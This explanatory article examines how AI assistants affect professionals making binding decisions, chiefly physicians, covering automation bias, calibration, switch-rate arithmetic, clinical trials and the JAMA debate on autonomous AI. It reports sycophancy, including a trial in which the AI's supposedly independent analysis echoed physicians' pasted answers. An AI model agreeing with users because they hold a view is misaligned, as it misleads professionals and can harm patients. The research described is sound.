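# How an AI assistant should behave when its user is a professional making binding decisions

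## What is a binding decision, and what could an assistant do differently?

General-purpose AI assistants are language models that answer questions in conversation, either in their own app or inside software that a hospital, court or audit firm already uses. Professionals have adopted them quickly. Monthly active users of OpenEvidence, an AI-based clinical information service, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which describes a study of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used the service. Auditors and some US federal judges also use AI tools. The decisions these professionals make take effect on other people, which raises the question of whether an assistant should behave differently with them than with everyone else.

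Suppose a physician pastes a patient's history into an assistant. The patient is 74 and takes lisinopril and spironolactone for heart failure. Both drugs can raise blood potassium. She now has a bladder infection, and the physician proposes a week of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, and asks whether that is right. The antibiotic can raise potassium too, and the combined rise can disturb her heart rhythm and kill her. Most physicians have learned this, but some will forget it on a busy afternoon. The history contains no recent blood test.

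In the OpenEvidence study, 51.9 percent of the 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and only 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they are less able to spot a bad answer.

### What makes the decision binding

A binding decision takes effect on other people because of the decider's office or licence. A prescription becomes one when the physician signs it. Other examples are a court's judgment and an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts.

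A binding decision affects third parties. The patient takes the tablets, the defendant goes to prison, and investors who have never met the auditor buy the shares. This matters because developers usually ask their models to defer to users about the users' own affairs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to respect the user's right to decide "about things within their own life and purview". A prescription is within the physician's purview but affects the patient's life, so the phrase only partly applies to the physician. The constitution also asks the model to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others.

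The professional is also personally answerable for the decision. A physician can lose a licence, an audit partner can face a regulator, and a judge must give reasons that a higher court may reject. The assistant faces none of these consequences. Being answerable gives the professional a motive to check the assistant's work, but it can also be a motive to defer to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that what looks like excessive trust in a system may be an attempt to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

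Finally, binding decisions are hard to reverse fully. The physician can stop the antibiotic on the second day but cannot undo a cardiac arrest. An appeal court can free a prisoner, but months later, and an auditor can withdraw an opinion after the market has traded on it. Askell and Carlsmith list reversibility among the factors that determine how much weight the model should give a possible harm, along with the number of people affected, whether anyone consented, and whether the model is the proximate cause. In the opening case these factors conflict. A human being stands between the assistant and the harm, which reduces the assistant's share of responsibility, but the patient may not know that anyone consulted an assistant, let alone have agreed to it.

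The boundary is not sharp. A law clerk's memo or a junior auditor's working paper binds nobody, but a binding decision may be based on it. A physician who asks about a personal pension is not making a binding decision, despite being a licensed professional.

### How an assistant differs from older decision support

Computers have advised clinicians for decades. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary on US rules, lists the usual functions: recommending orders, matching a patient's data to guidelines, and giving safety alerts and reminders about preventive care. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds AI tools that flag lung cancer on a radiograph or warn that a patient is at risk of sepsis, with the clinician as the "final filter".

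A conventional prescribing program would handle the opening case with a stored table of drug pairs. When the physician enters the order, the program finds the antibiotic and spironolactone in the table and displays a warning. It displays the same warning for that pair on every screen in the hospital because it has no way to take into account what the physician thinks.

A physician can challenge an assistant, and the assistant can ask questions back or change its answer under pressure. It also accepts any question. The maker of a sepsis alarm can measure how often the alarm is right because it does one thing, but nobody can measure an assistant's accuracy on every question a physician might type. The assistant also sees the user's own opinion. The physician in the opening case, for example, included an answer in the question instead of asking which antibiotic to give.

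Conversation also changes how a professional can check the advice. In 2016 the US Congress took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration recounts in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software should let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, without relying primarily on the recommendation itself. The basis is a single line and a reference in the drug-pair table, but with an assistant it is often a paragraph that the model composes on the spot. The model can compose an equally smooth paragraph in support of a wrong answer, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says that the fluent explanations accompanying a language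 model's output add to its credibility.

### The terms

Six terms recur in research on how people use such advice.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking | The assistant approves the plan, and the physician skips a potassium test that would otherwise have seemed obvious. |
| Anchoring | The pull that the first answer seen exerts on later judgment, in people and in models | With one antibiotic already on the screen, physician and assistant discuss its dose and never consider another. |
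| Overreliance | Following the assistant when it is wrong | The assistant approves the antibiotic, and the physician prescribes it. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting the assistant when it is right | The assistant warns about potassium, and the physician takes the warning for one more false alarm. |
| Sycophancy | A model's agreement with a user because the user holds the view, not because of evidence | The assistant approves the antibiotic that the physician proposes, but warns against the same drug when a neutral question names it. |
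| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right | Of the warnings that the assistant gives as "90 percent sure", nine in ten turn out to be correct. |

Automation bias is different from overreliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe the bias as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when better, contradictory information is available. This bias is a habit of mind, whereas overreliance, in the sense used here, occurs in a particular case when the assistant is wrong and the professional follows it. A physician who looks up a drug interaction in an outdated reference, finds nothing and then follows the assistant's wrong answer has overrelied without any automation bias. Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. *Enhancing Understanding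 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, also counts delegating decisions that nobody should delegate to a machine. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because an observer can identify overreliance from the right answer, the assistant's answer and what the professional did.

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not raise it (an error of omission). Conversation makes errors of omission harder to notice. If the physician asks whether the treatment is right and receives three good paragraphs on dose and duration that don't mention potassium, the physician may assume that potassium is not a concern.

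The older literature calls underreliance on automation "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) observes that false alarms often cause it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines anchoring together with automation bias among pathologists. Anchoring can also happen without a machine, as when a colleague's casual guess sways a physician. The physician's own proposal can likewise anchor an assistant that has read it.

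Romeo and Conti write about *trust* calibration, which means that a person's trust in a system fits what the system can do. Here, calibration means that the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This is different from accuracy. An assistant that is right six times in ten and reports 60 percent confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but not much use for prescribing.

### Four ways to reply

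Return to the physician, who is waiting for an answer. One possible reply holds the verdict back:

> Before I give a view, can you tell me why you chose this antibiotic, what else you considered, and what worries you most about giving it to this patient?

In this judgment-first order of work, the professional records a view before seeing the assistant's. Researchers class this among "cognitive forcing" techniques, which aim to make people think before they accept advice. The physician in the opening case has already named a drug, so the assistant can only ask for the physician's reasons and doubts. The hope is that listing the doubts will lead the physician to think of potassium unaided. However, asking first delays the assistant's answer, which may already be a good one. Each reason the physician gives also reveals more of the physician's opinion, which gives a sycophantic model more to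 agree with.

The assistant could instead put its disagreement where nobody can miss it:

> I disagree with this choice. This antibiotic can raise potassium, and so can both of her heart drugs. Together they can cause a fatal arrhythmia. I would look for a different antibiotic.

A different reply might call the plan reasonable, discuss the dose, and suggest only in its fifth sentence that the physician "consider monitoring electrolytes". That reply hints at the same danger. When the assistant's answer differs from the professional's, disagreeing openly therefore depends partly on where the assistant puts the disagreement and how plainly it words it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic".

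A reply could also report how sure the assistant is, and why:

> I am very confident that this combination can raise potassium dangerously; the interaction is in the standard references. I am much less confident about which alternative suits her, because the history includes no urine culture or recent kidney function results.

The difference between the two sentences is useful because it shows the physician which claim to rely on and which needs a blood test first. A general warning that AI can make mistakes casts the same doubt on every claim, so it doesn't help the physician decide what to check. Assistants can express confidence in numbers or in words, and either will mislead if poorly calibrated.

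*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that display the model's certainty. Judgment-first and stated confidence fit these categories. Open disagreement fits less well, probably because the categories were developed for systems that gave a recommendation without first hearing the user's.

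The fourth option is to answer the physician as the assistant would answer anyone, including the patient if she pasted in the same history. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses an earlier version of OpenAI's published specification, which already instructed models to avoid sycophancy, express uncertainty and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. A model that followed those instructions well would mention the potassium to anybody. On this view, a default that works is enough for professionals, and special treatment risks adding needless caveats and condescension about what users can handle, both of which Anthropic counts as failures. The weakness is that a general default has to suit people who are mostly deciding for themselves.

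The options can overlap. An assistant can open a reply by disagreeing and then state its confidence, but if it asks for the physician's judgment first, it delays both.

### Model behaviour and software design

Any of these behaviours can come from the model or from the software around it. The developer can train the model to ask for the physician's reasoning, or the operator (the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions) can instruct it to ask. The operator can also build a form that hides the assistant's answer until the physician has typed in a plan, without telling the model about the form. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes other friction of this kind, such as checklists, and timers that prevent a user from responding too quickly.

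Operators usually give their instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation and the user may never see. In Anthropic's example, the operator tells Claude that it is working with medical teams in intensive care units. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the operator the "developer" and ranks instructions in a chain of command, from highest to lowest: fixed rules, OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI can also be the developer itself, as it is for products like ChatGPT for Clinicians.

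A default's rank matters to the physician because it determines how easily the default can be set aside. In the version Mowshowitz describes, the rule against sycophancy sits at user level, so only an explicit instruction can override it. The rule about expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so the model might drop it in a hurried, terse exchange even though nobody asked it to.

Software and models also differ in how strictly they enforce a rule. Suppose the hospital instructs the assistant to ask for the clinician's reasoning before giving its answer, and the physician types "just tell me". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should generally side with the operator, here the hospital, unless that would keep users from help they urgently need or cause significant harm to third parties. If a patient is deteriorating in the next room, the model should answer right away. A locked form would still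 require the reasoning first, unless its designers had added an emergency button.

A form can fix the order in which physician and assistant give their views, but only the model can make the assistant object to the antibiotic. A display of confidence needs both software and model, since a coloured bar beside the answer is no more reliable than the model's estimate. There is a case for leaving whatever software can do to the operator, because the operator knows who its users are and the developer mostly does not. Shan Chen, who led research on sycophancy in medical answers, says in Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, "It’s very hard to align a model to every type of user". But when a physician uses an ordinary chat app, there is no hospital software in between, so the patient's only protection is what the model does by default.

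## How does an assistant change a professional's decisions?

An assistant can improve a decision only if its answer differs from the professional's and the professional changes the decision as a result. Some of these changes correct a mistake and others introduce one, so the assistant's effect depends on how often each happens.

### Counting the switches

Suppose a physician working alone decides 100 cases, each with one right answer, and gets 75 right. An assistant answering the same cases is right on 18 of the 25 the physician misses and wrong on 8 of the 75 the physician gets right.

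| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 67 | 8 | 75 |
| Physician wrong | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The assistant alone would get 85 of the 100 cases right. The simplest assumption is that consulting it doesn't change the physician's result in the 67 cases both get right or the 7 both get wrong. The physician's score with the assistant then depends on the other 26, which only one of them gets right.

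The correct-switch rate, *a*, is the share of the 18 correctable cases in which the physician changes to the assistant's right answer. The wrong-switch rate, *b*, is the share of the 8 in which the physician gives up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one. The physician's final score is

**75 + 18*a* − 8*b***

| How the physician uses the assistant | *a* | *b* | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
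| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Switches in half of all disagreements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Switches selectively | 0.9 | 0.2 | 89.6 |
| Never misjudges a disagreement | 1 | 0 | 93 |

A physician who tossed a coin at every disagreement would gain 9 cases, lose 4 and finish with 80. When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to 75 + 10*a*, which cannot exceed 85, so following the assistant more often can bring the pair up to the assistant's level but not past it. The selective physician gains 16.2 cases and loses only 1.6, so she beats the assistant.

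The pair beats the assistant alone when 75 + 18*a* − 8*b* is more than 85. Rearranged, the condition is

**8(1 − *b*) > 18(1 − *a*)**

The left side is the assistant's errors that the physician resists, and the right side is the assistant's corrections that the physician refuses. A physician who is never misled (*b* = 0) still has to accept more than 56 percent of the corrections. The threshold is about 64 percent at *b* = 0.2 and about 78 percent at *b* = 0.5. Beating the physician alone is much easier, because 18*a* only has to exceed 8*b*, so accepting 23 percent of the corrections is enough at *b* = 0.5.

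The formula also shows why making professionals warier can lead to worse decisions. If a warning cuts the wrong-switch rate from 0.5 to 0.2, it saves 2.4 cases. But if it also cuts the correct-switch rate from 0.5 to 0.3, it loses 3.6 cases, for a net loss of 1.2. The warning has reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

Counting cases treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If each wrong switch did three times the harm that a correct switch prevents, the coin-tossing physician would do more harm with the assistant than without it, because the 4 wrong switches would do 12 units of harm and the 9 correct ones would prevent only 9.

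### When the advice is wrong

In ordinary use nobody knows at the time which of an assistant's answers are wrong, so researchers studying how professionals switch to wrong answers usually plant the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

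Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

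The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70 percent of participants in both groups did, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. Training and free choice therefore did not protect them. The training may have helped somewhat, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

Because no group worked without AI, the 14-point gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of the good advice the other group received, so it does not measure the wrong-switch rate. Suppose the whole effect fell on the three altered cases. The raw gap in first-choice diagnoses, 14.4 points across six cases, would then be about 29 points on those three, and physicians given bad advice would have been right on roughly 62 percent of them. The published averages fit at least two wrong-switch rates, depending on how physicians would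 have done unaided. If they would have scored 75 percent, a correct-switch rate of 0.6 and a wrong-switch rate of 0.18 produce those figures. If they would have scored 90 percent, good advice added nothing, and the wrong-switch rate was about 0.32.

The trial also made the assistant wrong in half of the cases, compared with 15 in 100 in the worked example. Physicians might learn to distrust an assistant that fails this often, or might have less reason to doubt one that rarely fails. The trial is therefore good evidence that trained physicians voluntarily follow bad advice, but a poor guide to how many diagnoses an assistant spoils in a clinic. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later randomised trial, with 72 AI-trained physicians, of a nudge meant to counter the problem.

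### When the advice is right and physicians don't use it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier and better-known experiment that pointed to the opposite failure. In November and December 2023, 50 US physicians were given an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some had a language model as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only those resources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model did not save a significant amount of time either.

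In an exploratory comparison, the model answered the cases alone and scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), from the clinical reference service epocrates, reports the model's median score as 92 percent. The physicians with access to the model gained almost nothing from it, even though it did much better than they did. If their correct-switch and wrong-switch rates were equal, they behaved roughly as though they switched in one disagreement out of nine. This is only an analogy, because the graders awarded points for reasoning and did not simply mark each case right or wrong.

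Inexperience is one possible explanation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced generative AI system. A physician who asks a few isolated questions gets less from a model than one who gives it the whole case.

Goh and colleagues published another trial in 2025, on management decisions such as which treatment to start or which test to order next. Among its 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. The model alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, whereas the diagnosis trial had found a large gap between the two.

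Newer diagnosis trials have also produced larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75 percent, those who got the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 82 percent, and those who got it first scored 85 percent. The AI alone had the highest average, 87 percent, but its lead was not statistically significant. Clinicians who got the AI's opinion closed most of the gap to the AI, whereas those in the first Goh trial closed hardly any of theirs.

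But clinicians can close the distance without judging well. A clinician who copied every answer from the AI would also score 87 percent, and would do badly in a trial like that of Qazi and colleagues. To tell good judgment from copying, a trial has to report how clinicians did in the cases where the AI was wrong.

In the 2026 simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with a diagnostic assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant working alone. The physicians' odds of a correct result were 1.24 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they may have done considerably worse than the assistant or considerably better.

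### What the reviews of many experiments found

Single trials with 44 or 50 physicians leave wide margins of error. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and tasks ranged from diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

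The researchers expressed results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which makes experiments with different scoring systems comparable. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Someone who cared only about the measured result would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

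The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
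| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If participants had switched to the AI's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored between 73 and 81 percent on birds. They scored 90 percent, so they must have switched more readily when it was right. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

That may be true, but the switch-rate arithmetic offers another explanation, in which everybody judges disagreements equally well. Suppose people lean towards their own answers, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2. In the original example, where the assistant is stronger, they score 75 + 10.8 − 1.6 = 84.2, just below the assistant's 85. If the roles are swapped, so that the person scores 85 alone and the assistant 75, the assistant can correct 8 cases and spoil 18. The same people then score 85 + 4.8 − 3.6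 = 86.2, which is higher than either scores alone. A preference for one's own view does little harm when that view is usually the better one, but it does more when the assistant is stronger, because the person should then have given way in most disagreements.

If an assistant is weaker than its user, the main danger is that it talks the user out of right answers, so caution is useful. The greater danger with a stronger assistant is that the user rejects its good advice. An assistant that handles every kind of question will be weaker than a given specialist on some and stronger on others, and it often cannot tell which.

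Several features of the pooled experiments limit how widely the result applies. In about 85 percent of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed list of options, which is closer to a physician choosing a drug than to a judge drafting reasons. The average effect was more favourable for open-ended tasks such as writing (*g* = 0.19), but it was not clearly above zero. Many experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most participants could not argue with the system or ask it a question. The results also varied enormously, and sampling error explained almost none of the variation.

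Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the pair's performance on average, so a more informative reply does not necessarily lead to a better decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 articles, gives one reason. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI, including their trust in incorrect recommendations. In the formula, an explanation that raises both switch rates can leave the score roughly unchanged. The review also found, with some mixed results, that experts may benefit less from AI than non-experts, who make more mistakes for an assistant to correct.

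*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 review of 52 medical studies by Liu and colleagues. The review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. These findings resemble the general pattern, in which AI usually helps the professional but the team often does no better than the AI alone.

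Evidence on language models in particular is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that gave composite scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model had an average gain of 4.88 percentage points. A new study's result would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41, so the average is a very poor guide to the effect at any particular hospital. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not always outperform it.

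*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, nevertheless found that most published studies report benefits from human-AI teams. It adds that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of results for patients. Its conclusion differs from those of the more negative reviews partly because of what the teams were compared with. A study that compares assisted clinicians with unaided ones will usually find a benefit, even if the AI alone would have done better.

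People can still contribute when the AI is more accurate overall, provided that they and the AI fail on different cases. In the worked example, a score above 85 is possible because the physician gets 8 cases right that the assistant gets wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research which found that people and AI systems make systematically different errors, and that groups of several people and several AIs diagnosed written cases most accurately. A group can combine its members' answers by a fixed rule, but a lone physician with one assistant has to decide each disagreement personally, and the gain is lost in those decisions.

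### Does a physician make a stronger AI worse?

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla that took this evidence further. "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" argues that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians do, with or without AI's help. It argues that keeping humans in place to correct the AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). The four writers expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

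Emanuel and his co-authors first claim that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases. They also cite reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, which suggest that when an AI is better than people at a task, involving people makes the results worse. They offer two reasons for this. Experts in particular tend to distrust advice from algorithms, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment, and physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to supervise it.

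The switch-rate formula shows that the argument could hold even if physicians are neither stubborn nor deskilled. Suppose a better assistant is right on 23 of the physician's 25 misses and wrong on only 2 of the 75 successes, and so scores 96 alone. The selective physician from the first table, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, now scores 75 + 20.7 − 0.4 = 95.3. The physician's judgment is as good as before, when the pair scored 4.6 points more than the assistant alone, but the pair now scores 0.7 points less. Even a physician whom the assistant never misled would have to accept more than 91 percent of its corrections to score higher than the assistant alone.

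However, the loss is not inevitable, because it depends on the switch rates and on how many of the assistant's errors the physician can catch. Both can change with the design of the assistant and the training of the physician. The reviews cover only the pairings that researchers have tested. Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and they suggest giving each only the parts of a task that it does better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tried this.

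Nearly all the evidence in the JAMA article comes from written cases and simulations, as the article acknowledges and epocrates stresses. Emanuel and his co-authors also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the aim is to assess current models, but the experiments on human-AI pairs that support the rest of the argument are even older. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It is also relevant that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

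Medical bodies rejected the conclusion. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop and that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He also challenged the evidence, according to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 relayed a Wired report. He said that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the article's conclusion. He pointed to a February 2026 study in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

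Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered the point about that study in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They write that the people typing into the chatbot were passing on somebody else's symptoms and were not patients themselves, so "the worst headache of their life" could become a "bad headache". The criticism is fair, but one of the studies they offer instead, in which Google's AMIE system took better histories than physicians did, used actors as patients.

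The stronger evidence is a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient, and the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Because the visits were real, the study is evidence against the objection that AI outperforms physicians only on tidy written cases. It is weaker evidence that physicians considered good advice and rejected it, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations.

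Wachter agrees that AI, given a well-chosen set of facts, will often make better decisions about diagnosis and treatment than doctors, who may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose services beyond opening the door become obvious only after the hotel has installed an automatic one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians' errors kill people, whereas keeping a doorman does not.

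Sumant Ranji raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, warning that doing better on measurable steps of care does not necessarily make patients better off. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. This is a reason to be less confident in the JAMA article's conclusion, but it applies equally to studies that favour physicians with AI.

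Other statements from medical organisations are better read as positions on who should decide than as replies to the evidence. According to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the AMA's policy-making body had already resolved that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. On September 30, 2026, the US health secretary praised second opinions from AI, as Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. The AMA and five specialty societies, all listed in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), responded the next day with a joint statement objecting that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

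Professional bodies have an interest in keeping physicians in charge, and investors in autonomous care have the opposite interest. But their dispute is only partly relevant to an assistant whose user has to sign the decision. As long as a prescription requires a physician's signature, the assistant cannot act alone, and the comparison that matters to the patient is between the physician with and without the assistant. With the 96-point assistant, the selective physician gets 20 more cases right. If that physician accepted only half of the corrections instead of nine-tenths, about 9 of those 20 would be lost, while the assistant's own errors could lose the physician at most 2.

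## Should the assistant ask for the professional's judgment first?

A physician who reads the assistant's answer before forming a view starts from that answer. In the opening case, a reply that calls the antibiotic reasonable might settle the matter before the physician has thought about potassium. Asking for the physician's judgment first is meant to prevent this. A physician who has already typed "check potassium before starting" has a reason to pause if the assistant's answer doesn't mention potassium. The note also makes visible a disagreement that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. And writing it takes some clinical reasoning, which a physician who only reviews an assistant's answers may practise less and less.

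However, the physician's own note is an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) cites psychological research on why people find decisions hard to reverse. People are reluctant to abandon work they have already done, they look for evidence that confirms what they think, and they regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the outcome. Recording a view might therefore make physicians resist the assistant's corrections as well as its mistakes, which would lower both the correct-switch rate and the wrong-switch rate.

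### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders of work among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and was published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The physicians who graded the answers did not know which group each came from.

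The AI was GPT-4 with a custom system prompt. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the diagnoses and next steps the AI suggested, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticisms of each.

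| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the AI nothing beyond the required input | 11% | 33% |
| Physicians who would use the tool in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

Physicians in the AI-second group scored 75 percent on their first answers, using conventional resources alone, and the same physicians scored 82 percent after they saw the AI's view.

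The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. The AI-first group had a larger lead, 8.9 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that a physician would act on. This is the trial's best evidence against asking for the physician's judgment first, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, and making several comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance.

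Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's view took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in this group had not always followed the instructions. Some, for example, had pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding these six raised the group's average time to 723 seconds and widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant.

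Seeing the AI's view sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12 (8 percent), 11 of them by one point out of four. Such losses could be measured only in this group, because only its members had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. Physicians in the AI-first group may have given up as many right answers, or more, undetected.

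The trial says little about which order protects physicians better from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors.

### When the AI has read the physician's view

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on the answers physicians had just pasted in. To check, the team sampled 29 AI-second and 29 AI-first transcripts covering the same two written cases. In 48 percent of the AI-second transcripts, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. The AI in the AI-first transcripts had not seen a physician's answer, so the team compared its lists with what the AI-second physicians had written and found complete overlap in only 3 percent of comparisons. For the recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 52 percent of the AI-second group and 24 percent of the AI-first group.

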